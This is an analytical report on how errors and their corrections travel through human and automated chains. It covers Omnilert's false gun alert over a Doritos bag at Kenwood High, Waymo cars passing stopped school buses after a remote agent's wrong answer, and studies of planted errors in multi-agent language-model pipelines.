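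Mitchell maintained days later that the picture still looked like a gun to most people, while Allen said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the mistake was. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and to an object extending slightly beyond his fingers. If that is right, training the software to recognise snack bags might not prevent similar false alerts.

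### Where the cancellation stopped

The district initially said the principal hadn't known about the cancellation. According to the inspector general's account, reported by The Baltimore Banner, the alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. A text message about the cancellation followed, but the principal overlooked it. She had opened the alert from a text, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that a person zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation.

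According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights organisation representing the students, the principal then sent the resource officer a screenshot from the original alert, and the officer forwarded it to the police. The two messages therefore took these routes:

Alarm: software → Omnilert's reviewers → principal and other recipients → school resource officer → local precinct → officers at the school

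Cancellation: district and police reviewers → principal and other recipients

The principal received both the alarm and its cancellation, but only the alarm was passed on, as a screenshot that later messages could not update. The alarm also became more definite as it spread. At 7:04 it concerned a possible gun and was awaiting review, but the officers who arrived at 7:23 were responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

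Part of the police department had known since 7:06 that the alert was false, because a police sergeant had helped cancel it. The officers who drove to the school evidently did not know this. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Similarly, in Toledo, the dispatcher's correction reached one officer but not his backup.

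### What a reliable withdrawal needs

A withdrawal has to reach everyone who might act on the alarm. At Kenwood, sending it to the original recipients wasn't enough, because the alarm had spread to people who weren't on the list. A sender can't know who will receive a forwarded screenshot, but the system could stamp "cancelled" across the picture as soon as the reviewers reject it. Anyone who opened the link after 7:06 would then have seen the word even when zooming in, and it would probably have appeared in the screenshot too.

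The system could also require recipients to acknowledge a cancellation. The lawsuit alleges that the principal never acknowledged this one. Someone watching for missing replies would have had 11 minutes to phone her. But the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and people would soon become careless if they had to chase every recipient after each one. A more practical rule would require an acknowledgement only from someone who opens a cancelled alert, before the system shows the picture.

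Another safeguard is an expiry time. The alert was 13 minutes old by 7:17, so it would already have been void if alerts lapsed after five minutes unless safety staff validated them. Expiry should prompt a new check, because simply discarding old alerts would be dangerous if reviewers were slow to respond to one about a real gun.

The most useful safeguard is to check an alert's status immediately before anyone acts on it, because this works even after several people have relayed the alarm. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers and tell those officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, so even a late check could have stopped the response.

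People need a dependable way to make that check. The principal told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, though it is unclear whether she did so before or after reporting the alert. With a shared record of each alert's status, people could check without making a phone call.

It should be possible to reverse a cancellation, because the reviewers could be wrong. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That makes sense when the dispute is about a picture, but a principal who sees a gun in person has new evidence and should call the police at once.

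### What "functioned as intended" covers

Omnilert said it regretted the incident but that "the process functioned as intended", Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check.

This is a fair description of the two minutes from 7:04 to 7:06, but by that standard almost any false alarm that someone eventually reviews is a success. It also leaves out Omnilert's own reviewers, who are part of the service the district pays for. The inspector general found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. In this case, the reviewers forwarded an image they should have filtered out.

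Principals also receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The system sends a principal a picture of an apparent gun at her own school and relies on her to leave the response to others. Even the district was unsure of its rules. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified on the Thursday after the incident that administrators should work directly with central security staff. Since the spokesperson got this wrong days later, it isn't surprising that a worried principal did so within minutes. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before activating the system, but it provided no attendance logs.

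Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Because 96% of the objects the software flags are filtered out before that stage, about 400 of every 10,000 reach the district and fewer than four need police. The lawsuit overstates the problem when it describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, real guns are so rare, as wanted cars were in Roseville, that nearly every alert ends in a decision not to call the police.

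A small failure rate therefore matters. Suppose the district receives 2,000 alerts that it cancels, and each goes to five school employees. That gives 10,000 chances for someone to miss a cancellation and act on the alert. Even if staff respond correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, the district should expect one case like Kenwood.

The police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". At best, this defends the individual officers, but it doesn't explain why the department sent them to an alert that its own sergeant had helped cancel.

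Critics reject the claim that the system worked. *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (Branch, 2025) argues that a system needs questioning if its success includes pointing guns at a child with a snack. Chaz Arnett, a law professor at the University of Maryland, called the superintendent's position "quite frankly insane" in The Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen, Guns Drawn*. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, gave a more useful diagnosis, telling The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes have "multiple failure points". Omnilert's reviewers, the principal, the resource officer and the precinct each had a chance to stop this one.

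The district had a review procedure that caught the error, but it lacked a dependable way to ensure that people acted on the result. The students' complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), therefore overstates the problem when it alleges that officials introduced the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts".

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. But software that doesn't use race could still produce more false alerts for some groups, for instance if it separates dark objects from dark skin poorly in dim light. Ruling this out would require comparing false alert rates between groups. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students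 had been white, which can't be answered by examining the software.

### Changes in Baltimore County

The district retrained all its administrators in November 2025 and told them to take any concerns about an alert to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police reminded resource officers of the procedure for alerts after school hours. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

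Training is probably the weakest of these measures, because it depends on a frightened person remembering a procedure. A clearer app or a shorter list of recipients would help even someone who had forgotten the procedure. But none of them puts cancellations into the police dispatch system, so a precinct could still act on a forwarded screenshot.

Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that limiting the recipients can prevent miscommunication. He also said the district had had no false positives, but he described alerts about students playing with toy weapons, which he may not count as false. His approach would have prevented the Kenwood response, but it would also have left fewer people to notice if the security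 team wrongly dismissed a real gun.

### Parkville and Antioch

On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun* reports that police arrived around 5 p.m., moved students to a safe place and searched the building. They found no threat, as Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) also reports. It is unclear whether the district's safety staff had validated the alert. If they had, the problem differed from Kenwood's, because there was no correct cancellation to miss.

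In May 2026, a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert, alleging the opposite error. In the January 2025 shooting, another student killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. The lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the first shots. The court has not established this. If it is true, human review could not have helped, since the reviewers see only what the software flags. Omnilert could make the software more sensitive, but the software would then flag more harmless objects, and schools would have more alerts to cancel.

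### The 2026 lawsuit

Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They seek damages and a court order barring the district and the county from using Omnilert's gun detector, or a similar system, until they have staff training and adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims. Omnilert apologised for the fear the students and their relatives had felt and said it was studying the lawsuit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). The district's $2.6 million contract with the company runs until 2027, and Kenwood still uses the system, according to the complaint.

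## Waymo and stopped school buses: a wrong answer from the human backup

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. In the Baltimore County case, by contrast, the people who checked the gun alert were right, but their answer didn't reach the officers on the road.

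### From seeing a bus to driving past it

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out small hinged stop signs called stop arms. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, though the rules for wider roads vary. Drivers have to stay stopped until the signals end, rather than stopping briefly and then going as they would at an ordinary stop sign.

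Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its cars with software that works in stages. Perception software identifies what the cameras and other sensors pick up, such as a bus, a red light or a stop arm. Prediction software estimates what everything nearby will do next, such as whether the bus is about to pull away. Planning software then chooses the car's path and speed. When a situation is unclear, the car can send a question to remote assistance, a person elsewhere who gives information or advice while the software keeps control of the car.

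An error at any stage can send the car past the bus. Waymo has traced one group of violations to its prediction and planning software. In the January incident, a person gave a wrong answer.

### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but can't impose rules, is examining the case. Its preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was a clear day and the road was dry. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

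Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, in the lane to the Waymo's right, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently with human drivers, and there was no crash.

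If the software had failed to recognise the bus, the car would probably never have stopped. The software's uncertainty was useful because it led the car to wait and request help, but the human backup then gave the wrong answer. The car would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the arms to fold in without requesting help. The driver behind may also have taken the car's wrong move as a sign that the road was clear.

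The software still shares some of the responsibility. Even in good light, the car needed help with something most people can see at a glance. It also treated a one-word answer from the human backup in Michigan as permission to go while the stop arms were still out. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore has a misleading headline, since the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

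### Why a person might answer "No"

The preliminary account doesn't explain what the agent saw or how long they had to answer, but several things could have made a mistake more likely.

The human backup may not have had a clear view of the bus's signals. Three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, and any of them could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so a still picture or a stuttering video can show them as off. Waymo has since worked with the school district on tests of stop-arm lights, which suggests that the company considers the lights' appearance part of the problem.

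The question was also poorly worded because it covered two things at once. A "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car's software couldn't distinguish the two. Separate questions about the red lights and the stop arms would have let the software compare each answer with its sensor readings. A "can't tell" option would have let the agent abstain, in which case the car should have stayed where it was.

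Time pressure may also have contributed to the error. The car was blocking a lane with another driver behind it, and the agent may have seen other cars passing the bus as if nothing required them to stop. Psychologists have also found that people searching images miss a target more often when it is rare. If most of the buses that agents see have their signals off, they could get into the habit of answering "No". Expectation may have similarly misled the police officers in Sherwood who missed the difference between the X on a licence plate and the Y in the alert. Waymo hasn't disclosed how often the right answer is "Yes", which would help show whether expectation misled the agent too.

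School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, who asked Waymo and its competitors about their remote staff. Every company refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. The delay between car and agent varied widely, and each company set its own safe limit. Markey also criticised Waymo for using overseas agents, many of whom had no American driving licence. Those concerns can't explain this incident, because the agent was in Michigan and was asked about what was visible, not about traffic law.

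### The arithmetic of a human backup

A remote agent is a component with an error rate, like a camera or a plate reader. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Suppose there are 5,000 encounters a week with buses whose signals are on. Suppose also that the cars ask for help in 2% of them and that agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of those questions. If the cars always follow the answer, then:

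Illegal passes per week = 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1

Agents who are right 99% of the time would therefore still send about one car a week past a loading bus. Whether they help depends on what the cars would do without them. If the cars would guess, and guess wrong in 20 of the 100 doubtful cases each week, the agents prevent 19 illegal passes a week. If the cars would wait until the signals ended, the agents add about one illegal pass a week and prevent none.

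A car that never moves without certainty can also be dangerous. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. But at a school bus, a wrong "Yes" only keeps the car waiting for a bus that isn't loading, which is much less dangerous than a wrong "No" that sends it through a place where a child may be about to cross.

Suppose an illegal pass is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait. The car should then move only if the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. Suppose the car is initially 90% sure that they are on, and the agent is right 99% of the time whether they are on or off. After a "No", the chance that they are on is

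(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

This chance is far too high to justify moving. The answer should lower the car's estimate, not replace it. A second "No" would bring the chance down to about 0.09%, just under the limit, if the second agent's errors were independent of the first's. But two agents watching the same obstructed video could easily make the same mistake.

A signal from the bus itself would be a better second source. School Bus Fleet also mentions HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, a commercial product that lets buses warn approaching vehicles. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could avoid the buses altogether by using the positions shown in online tracking apps. Neither source would depend on how the bus looked to a camera, though a tracking app may be too slow or imprecise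 to show whether the stop arms are out.

### The earlier fault in the software

The federal investigation began with a different kind of error. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, Georgia, a Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

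Waymo explained the error in an NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

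The car's prediction software misjudged the situation, and its planning software then acted on that error under a rule that was sensible in other settings. Better recognition of buses would not have helped, because the car had already stopped or slowed for the bus.

Koopman points out that if a software release introduces a fault, the miles driven on earlier versions are poor evidence that the new one is safe. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before this release existed.

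The explanation doesn't cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded six illegal passes since May. Any that took place before the new software arrived must have had another cause.

### The update and the recall

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and on the 30th a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over clearing the way.

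On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district had documented 19 illegal passes. LAist reports that in one, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

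Waymo refused to suspend service but agreed to the recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and had already installed a software update that it considered a finished repair, so no car had to go to a garage.

### Judging the repair from incident counts

The district's lawyers cited five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had told them the updates were in place. This is weak evidence that the update failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The later incidents are more informative. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses in early December, and that two or three more violations followed. Austin's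 total reached 24 by mid-January, and Atlanta's rose from six to nine by late January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes a further Austin case on 25 March.

Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after the update, but that alone doesn't show that the original fault remained. The update was meant to keep the planning software from clearing the way for a stopped school bus. Even if it worked perfectly, the human backup in Michigan could still give a wrong answer. Judging the repair therefore requires knowing what caused each later incident as well as how many there were.

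On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find those causes and decide whether the update was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own fleet according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, according to the agency and *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

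NHTSA's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In the public counts, however, most incidents came before the fix. Austin and Atlanta had reported 25 incidents by early December, nearly all from before the update was complete, and about nine more by the end of March. NHTSA must therefore know of incidents missing from these counts, or count them differently.

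Even if most incidents came after the update, the rate could have fallen, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November 2025 and 60 in the following year, which had about 35 weeks of school. Then:

Before the update: 40 / 9 ≈ 4.4 per school week

After the update: 60 / 35 ≈ 1.7 per school week

The rate would have fallen by about 60%. But if all 60 later incidents had happened by the end of January, within about eight weeks of school, the rate would have risen to 7.5 a week. Without the dates, "most" is consistent with either a large improvement or a serious deterioration.

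The number of cars also changed. A recall notice from May 2026, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles, about a quarter more than the school bus recall, although it included a newer generation of the driving system. With more cars encountering school buses, the number of incidents could rise even if each car drove better. Publicity probably also led people to report more incidents. Koopman notes that Austin catches violations with cameras on its buses, whereas Atlanta depends on people noticing them.

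### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the new query that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. This is the company's own statement, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. An agent's wrong answer on a street with no camera would probably go unrecorded.

Still, if the statement is true, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where all 519 school buses have cameras. The district's count of violations rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, or nearly one per school week. At that rate, there would have been more than a dozen violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Even at half that rate, it would be very unlikely for there to be none.

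Violations continued for months after the November update, so a later improvement would not show that the update was enough. Waymo may have made further changes to its software, its instructions to agents or its routes. The January incident also suggests a simple change, which is to require a second confirmation before any car passes a vehicle that might be a school bus. This would not need new software for recognising buses.

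### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo also said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and Peña repeated in January that their performance was "superior to human drivers". Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

The bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, nearly all by human drivers. If half of those happened between August and mid-January, Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of the total. Whether Waymo's cars broke the law more often than other drivers depends on their share of the traffic around stopped buses. If their share was 1%, they broke it less often, but if it was 0.1%, they broke it about seven times as often. Koopman's estimate would be right if their share was about 0.07%.

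The national figures don't settle the question either. School transport officials estimate that drivers illegally pass school buses about 42 million times a year, but the estimate doesn't include how often drivers stopped.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes the company's claim of 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers. That measure matters more for overall safety, but a car could do very well on it and still handle school buses badly. Peña also stressed that none of the violations had caused a collision. With so few known cases, this is only slightly reassuring. If one illegal pass in 50 ended in a collision, there would still be an even chance of no collisions in the 34 passes that the two districts reported.

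The best denominator for the violation rate is the number of times a car meets a stopped school bus with its signals on. Miles driven would help a little, but most miles involve no school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, and when the cars had requested remote help during the reported incidents. Comparing violations per encounter before and after 17 November would show whether the cars had improved. To measure the remote agents' error rate, Waymo would also have to check a sample of their answers against video, including those that led to no complaint.

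## Planted errors in chains of language-model agents

Outsiders can't tell how often Waymo's remote agents give wrong answers. Researchers who study chains of language-model agents avoid this problem by inserting one known error, such as a false number, early in the chain. They then check whether each later agent's output repeats, enlarges, weakens or corrects the error. Many also run the same task without the error to measure how much damage it caused.

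Nearly all of these experiments use text. They show what happens after a system has written down a visual error, such as a digit misread from a scan, but not how often such errors occur. The tasks are mostly small or artificial, and stronger models have since replaced most of those tested. The differences between set-ups are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Automatic scoring can also count a correction as further spread of an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and some of their instructions contained planted errors. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the automatic judge counted the report as a mistake too.

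### Failed tools and wrong values

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, OrchestraBench, used a chain of calculations in which each stage needs the previous stage's result and has an exact right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out all the stages. The 750 runs covered five kinds of fault and chains of three to seven stages, with 30 runs for each combination. The table gives the average number of later stages with a wrong result.

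| Fault | Chain of 3 | Chain of 5 | Chain of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The faults in the last row corrupted every later stage in every run. A failed tool corrupted no later stages because the agent did the calculation itself.

The agent could recover from a failed tool because the failure was visible and it still had the numbers it needed. In a polluted context, the wrong value looked like any other, and the agent had nothing to compare it against. To test how much this missing information mattered, Chen and colleagues invited the model to correct the error, with and without the right value from the earlier stage. It recovered in 67% of runs with the right value and in 8% without it, which was no better than when it wasn't invited to correct the error.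 The comparison used only 24 pairs of runs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The pattern was similar when the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan application that passed through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. No run recovered from any of the three worst faults, as before, but recovery from failed tools fell from 100% to 70%. A stronger model made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both recovered from every failed tool, but Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in only 10% of runs and from the other two severe faults in none.

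Errors spread more in the arithmetic task than they might in other tasks. If each stage calculates with the previous result, one wrong result makes all the later ones wrong unless an agent repairs it. In a written report, an agent may leave the wrong number out.

### A false cost figure becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed false numbers through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer approves the result. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it.

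In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, although the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a false 8.3% rise in costs. The writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and invents a cause for them, supply chain disruption. The reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent, which is all the reviewer can check without the filing.

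Singh and Pawar model an error's progress through the chain as a Markov process with four states. The error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. In a Markov process, the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state.

To measure the process, they planted 346 errors in answers to 140 questions about real filings, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. All the agents in this first experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o, acting as a checker without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the finished reports. A simple program that compared numbers with reference values flagged 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the finished reports. Neither checker flagged anything for 23.7% of the errors in the finished reports.

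Singh and Pawar count these as errors that survived undetected, but some may have disappeared, since a checker also finds nothing if the writer has left the false figure out. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the false figures were missing from the final reports even though nobody had checked them.

### A calculation with the gates

In that later experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a gate after each of the first three agents. Each gate was a fixed program that compared the numbers with reference values, allowing a difference of 2%, and added a correction for the next agent when it found a mismatch. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. The shares that escaped were therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which Singh and Pawar use as the transition rates of their Markov model. Multiplying them gives the predicted share of errors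 that pass all three gates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%, or 37 of the 346 errors

Of the planted errors, 80 (23.1%) passed all three gates unflagged. The final reports contained 56 false figures (16.2%), fewer than 80 because agents drop some numbers anyway. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6% and 16.2% to rounding and changes of format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

The multiplication itself is the bigger problem. It is valid only if each rate describes the errors that got past the earlier gates, whereas the published rates appear to be shares of all 346. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two gates caught only five of those. The chance that an error missed by the first gate also escaped the other two was therefore

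80 / 85 ≈ 94%

and not the 43% that comes from multiplying 0.483 by 0.893. The gates ran the same program with the same reference values, so they mostly missed the same errors.

The 89.3% rate at the third gate is also misleading. After the first two gates, only about a quarter of the false figures were still in the writer's text, so few were left for the third gate to catch. If all the errors it flagged were among those, it caught more than 40% of them. The rate is therefore weak evidence for Singh and Pawar's interpretation that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative.

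### Where to place a gate

Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. A single check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, while the three gates reduced it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, their end check could only detect errors, while the gates could also pass corrections to the next agent. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better, since the number-matching program in the first experiment still flagged about two-thirds of the errors at that stage.

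Singh and Pawar's advice to put the first gate before any agent calculates with a number is still sound. Comparing $71.2 billion with the figure in a filing takes one step, but checking that costs rose by 8.3% requires the costs for two years and a calculation. The first gate caught 261 of the 266 errors that any gate caught. They also recommend checking information before an agent saves it to shared memory, where every later agent may use it, and at points where several agents' work is combined.

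Catching the error did not always produce a correct report. In 87 of the 266 cases, the agents removed the false number but didn't replace it with the correct one. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value instead of attaching a note about the mistake. Only one of the 266 interventions was a false alarm.

These gates had the correct values to check against, which few real pipelines do. A working system would have to read the filing again, and the same software could repeat its mistake. Checking only whether a number seems plausible is much weaker. When five language models examined the researcher's output without reference values, they caught between 51% (Llama 3 70B) and 87% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. They found false percentages more easily than false dollar amounts, which can be wrong by billions and still look reasonable for a large company. Singh and Pawar give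 no false-alarm rate for these models, which matters because a model that flagged every number would have caught 100% of the errors.

### A chain that corrected more than it amplified

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors usually shrank as a text passed between agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The paper describes runs with planted errors but gives no separate results for them, so the figures here concern mistakes the models made themselves.

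The researchers split each answer into individual claims and traced the false ones from agent to agent. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. It left 21.3% as they were and amplified 7.3%. In chains of three agents, an overall score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

Part of that fall came from the order of the models. The average scores for GPT-5.3 and Llama match those for the first and third positions to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 must always have written first and Llama last. Another test, which used all six orders, helps to separate the effect of position from that of the model. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and about 0.33 when it wrote last, so later agents improved on earlier ones. Chains that ended with Llama scored better still, at about 0.27.

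The corrections also lowered factual accuracy slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, apparently because later agents removed or altered some true details along with the false ones.

Like Singh and Pawar's analyst and writer, these agents had no documents to consult, but they could draw on their training, which included plenty about photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A model can recognise a false claim about chloroplasts, but it probably doesn't remember one company's costs for a particular year. It is also unlikely to know the correct digits when an invoice or licence plate has been misread.

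### When a message overrides the evidence

An agent may not use the original evidence even when it has access to it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent everything it needed to answer a question, such as retrieved passages or the structure of a database, and compared its answers with and without a message from an earlier agent. The receiving models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

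In 2,667 cases, the receiver could answer correctly from the evidence alone. The message led it to a wrong answer in 297 of these (11.1%), and the rate was 32% for one combination of model and task. The 2,667 cases include some where the message was right, so the rate for wrong messages is probably higher. The researchers examined 82 of the changed answers, and 77 matched the wrong answer in the message.

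The message, not just random variation, led the receivers to change their answers. On a database task, Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reconsider its answer the same number of times with and without the message. It abandoned 17 correct answers with the message and two without it.

Several obvious remedies failed. Telling the receiver to prioritise the evidence didn't reduce the problem, and neither did labelling the message as unverified. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't help either, because it often switched to the wrong answer afterwards. Similarly, the police officers in Sherwood had the correct licence plate in front of them and still acted on the alert.

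Telling the receiving agent exactly where the message was wrong helped most, and a general warning helped less. But a system would have to locate the error before it could give such a specific warning, and locating an error takes most of the effort of correcting it.

Withholding messages is risky because they are often useful. When the earlier agent was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. A filter would therefore do more good than harm on the database task only if at least 66% of the messages it removed were wrong. On one of the question-answering tasks, the threshold was 94%.

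### One agent's error and everyone's error

The damage also depends on how many agents receive the wrong information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six arrangements of agents, including simple chains, debates and votes. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-122B and answered questions that required facts from several documents. When a factual error reached only one agent, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When the error was in the input shared by all the agents, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

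If only one agent has the false fact, the others can still work from the true one, but if the false fact is in the shared input, comparing the agents' answers may only confirm it. Even the strongest of the three models lost 21 to 33 points in the six arrangements when the error was shared. A misread digit in a shared document store is an error of this kind.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread from tests of the individual agents. They ran each task with and without the planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. In a simple chain with one kind of error, the prediction is a product:

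change in the final answer = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ × size of the planted change

Here m is the factor by which an agent multiplies a change when passing it on. An agent with m = 0.5 halves an error, and one with m = 1.2 enlarges it by a fifth. If three agents in a row have factors of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2, then 48% of the planted change reaches the final answer. The full method replaces each factor with a matrix, because one kind of error can turn into another. It then adds up the effects along all the routes through the system.

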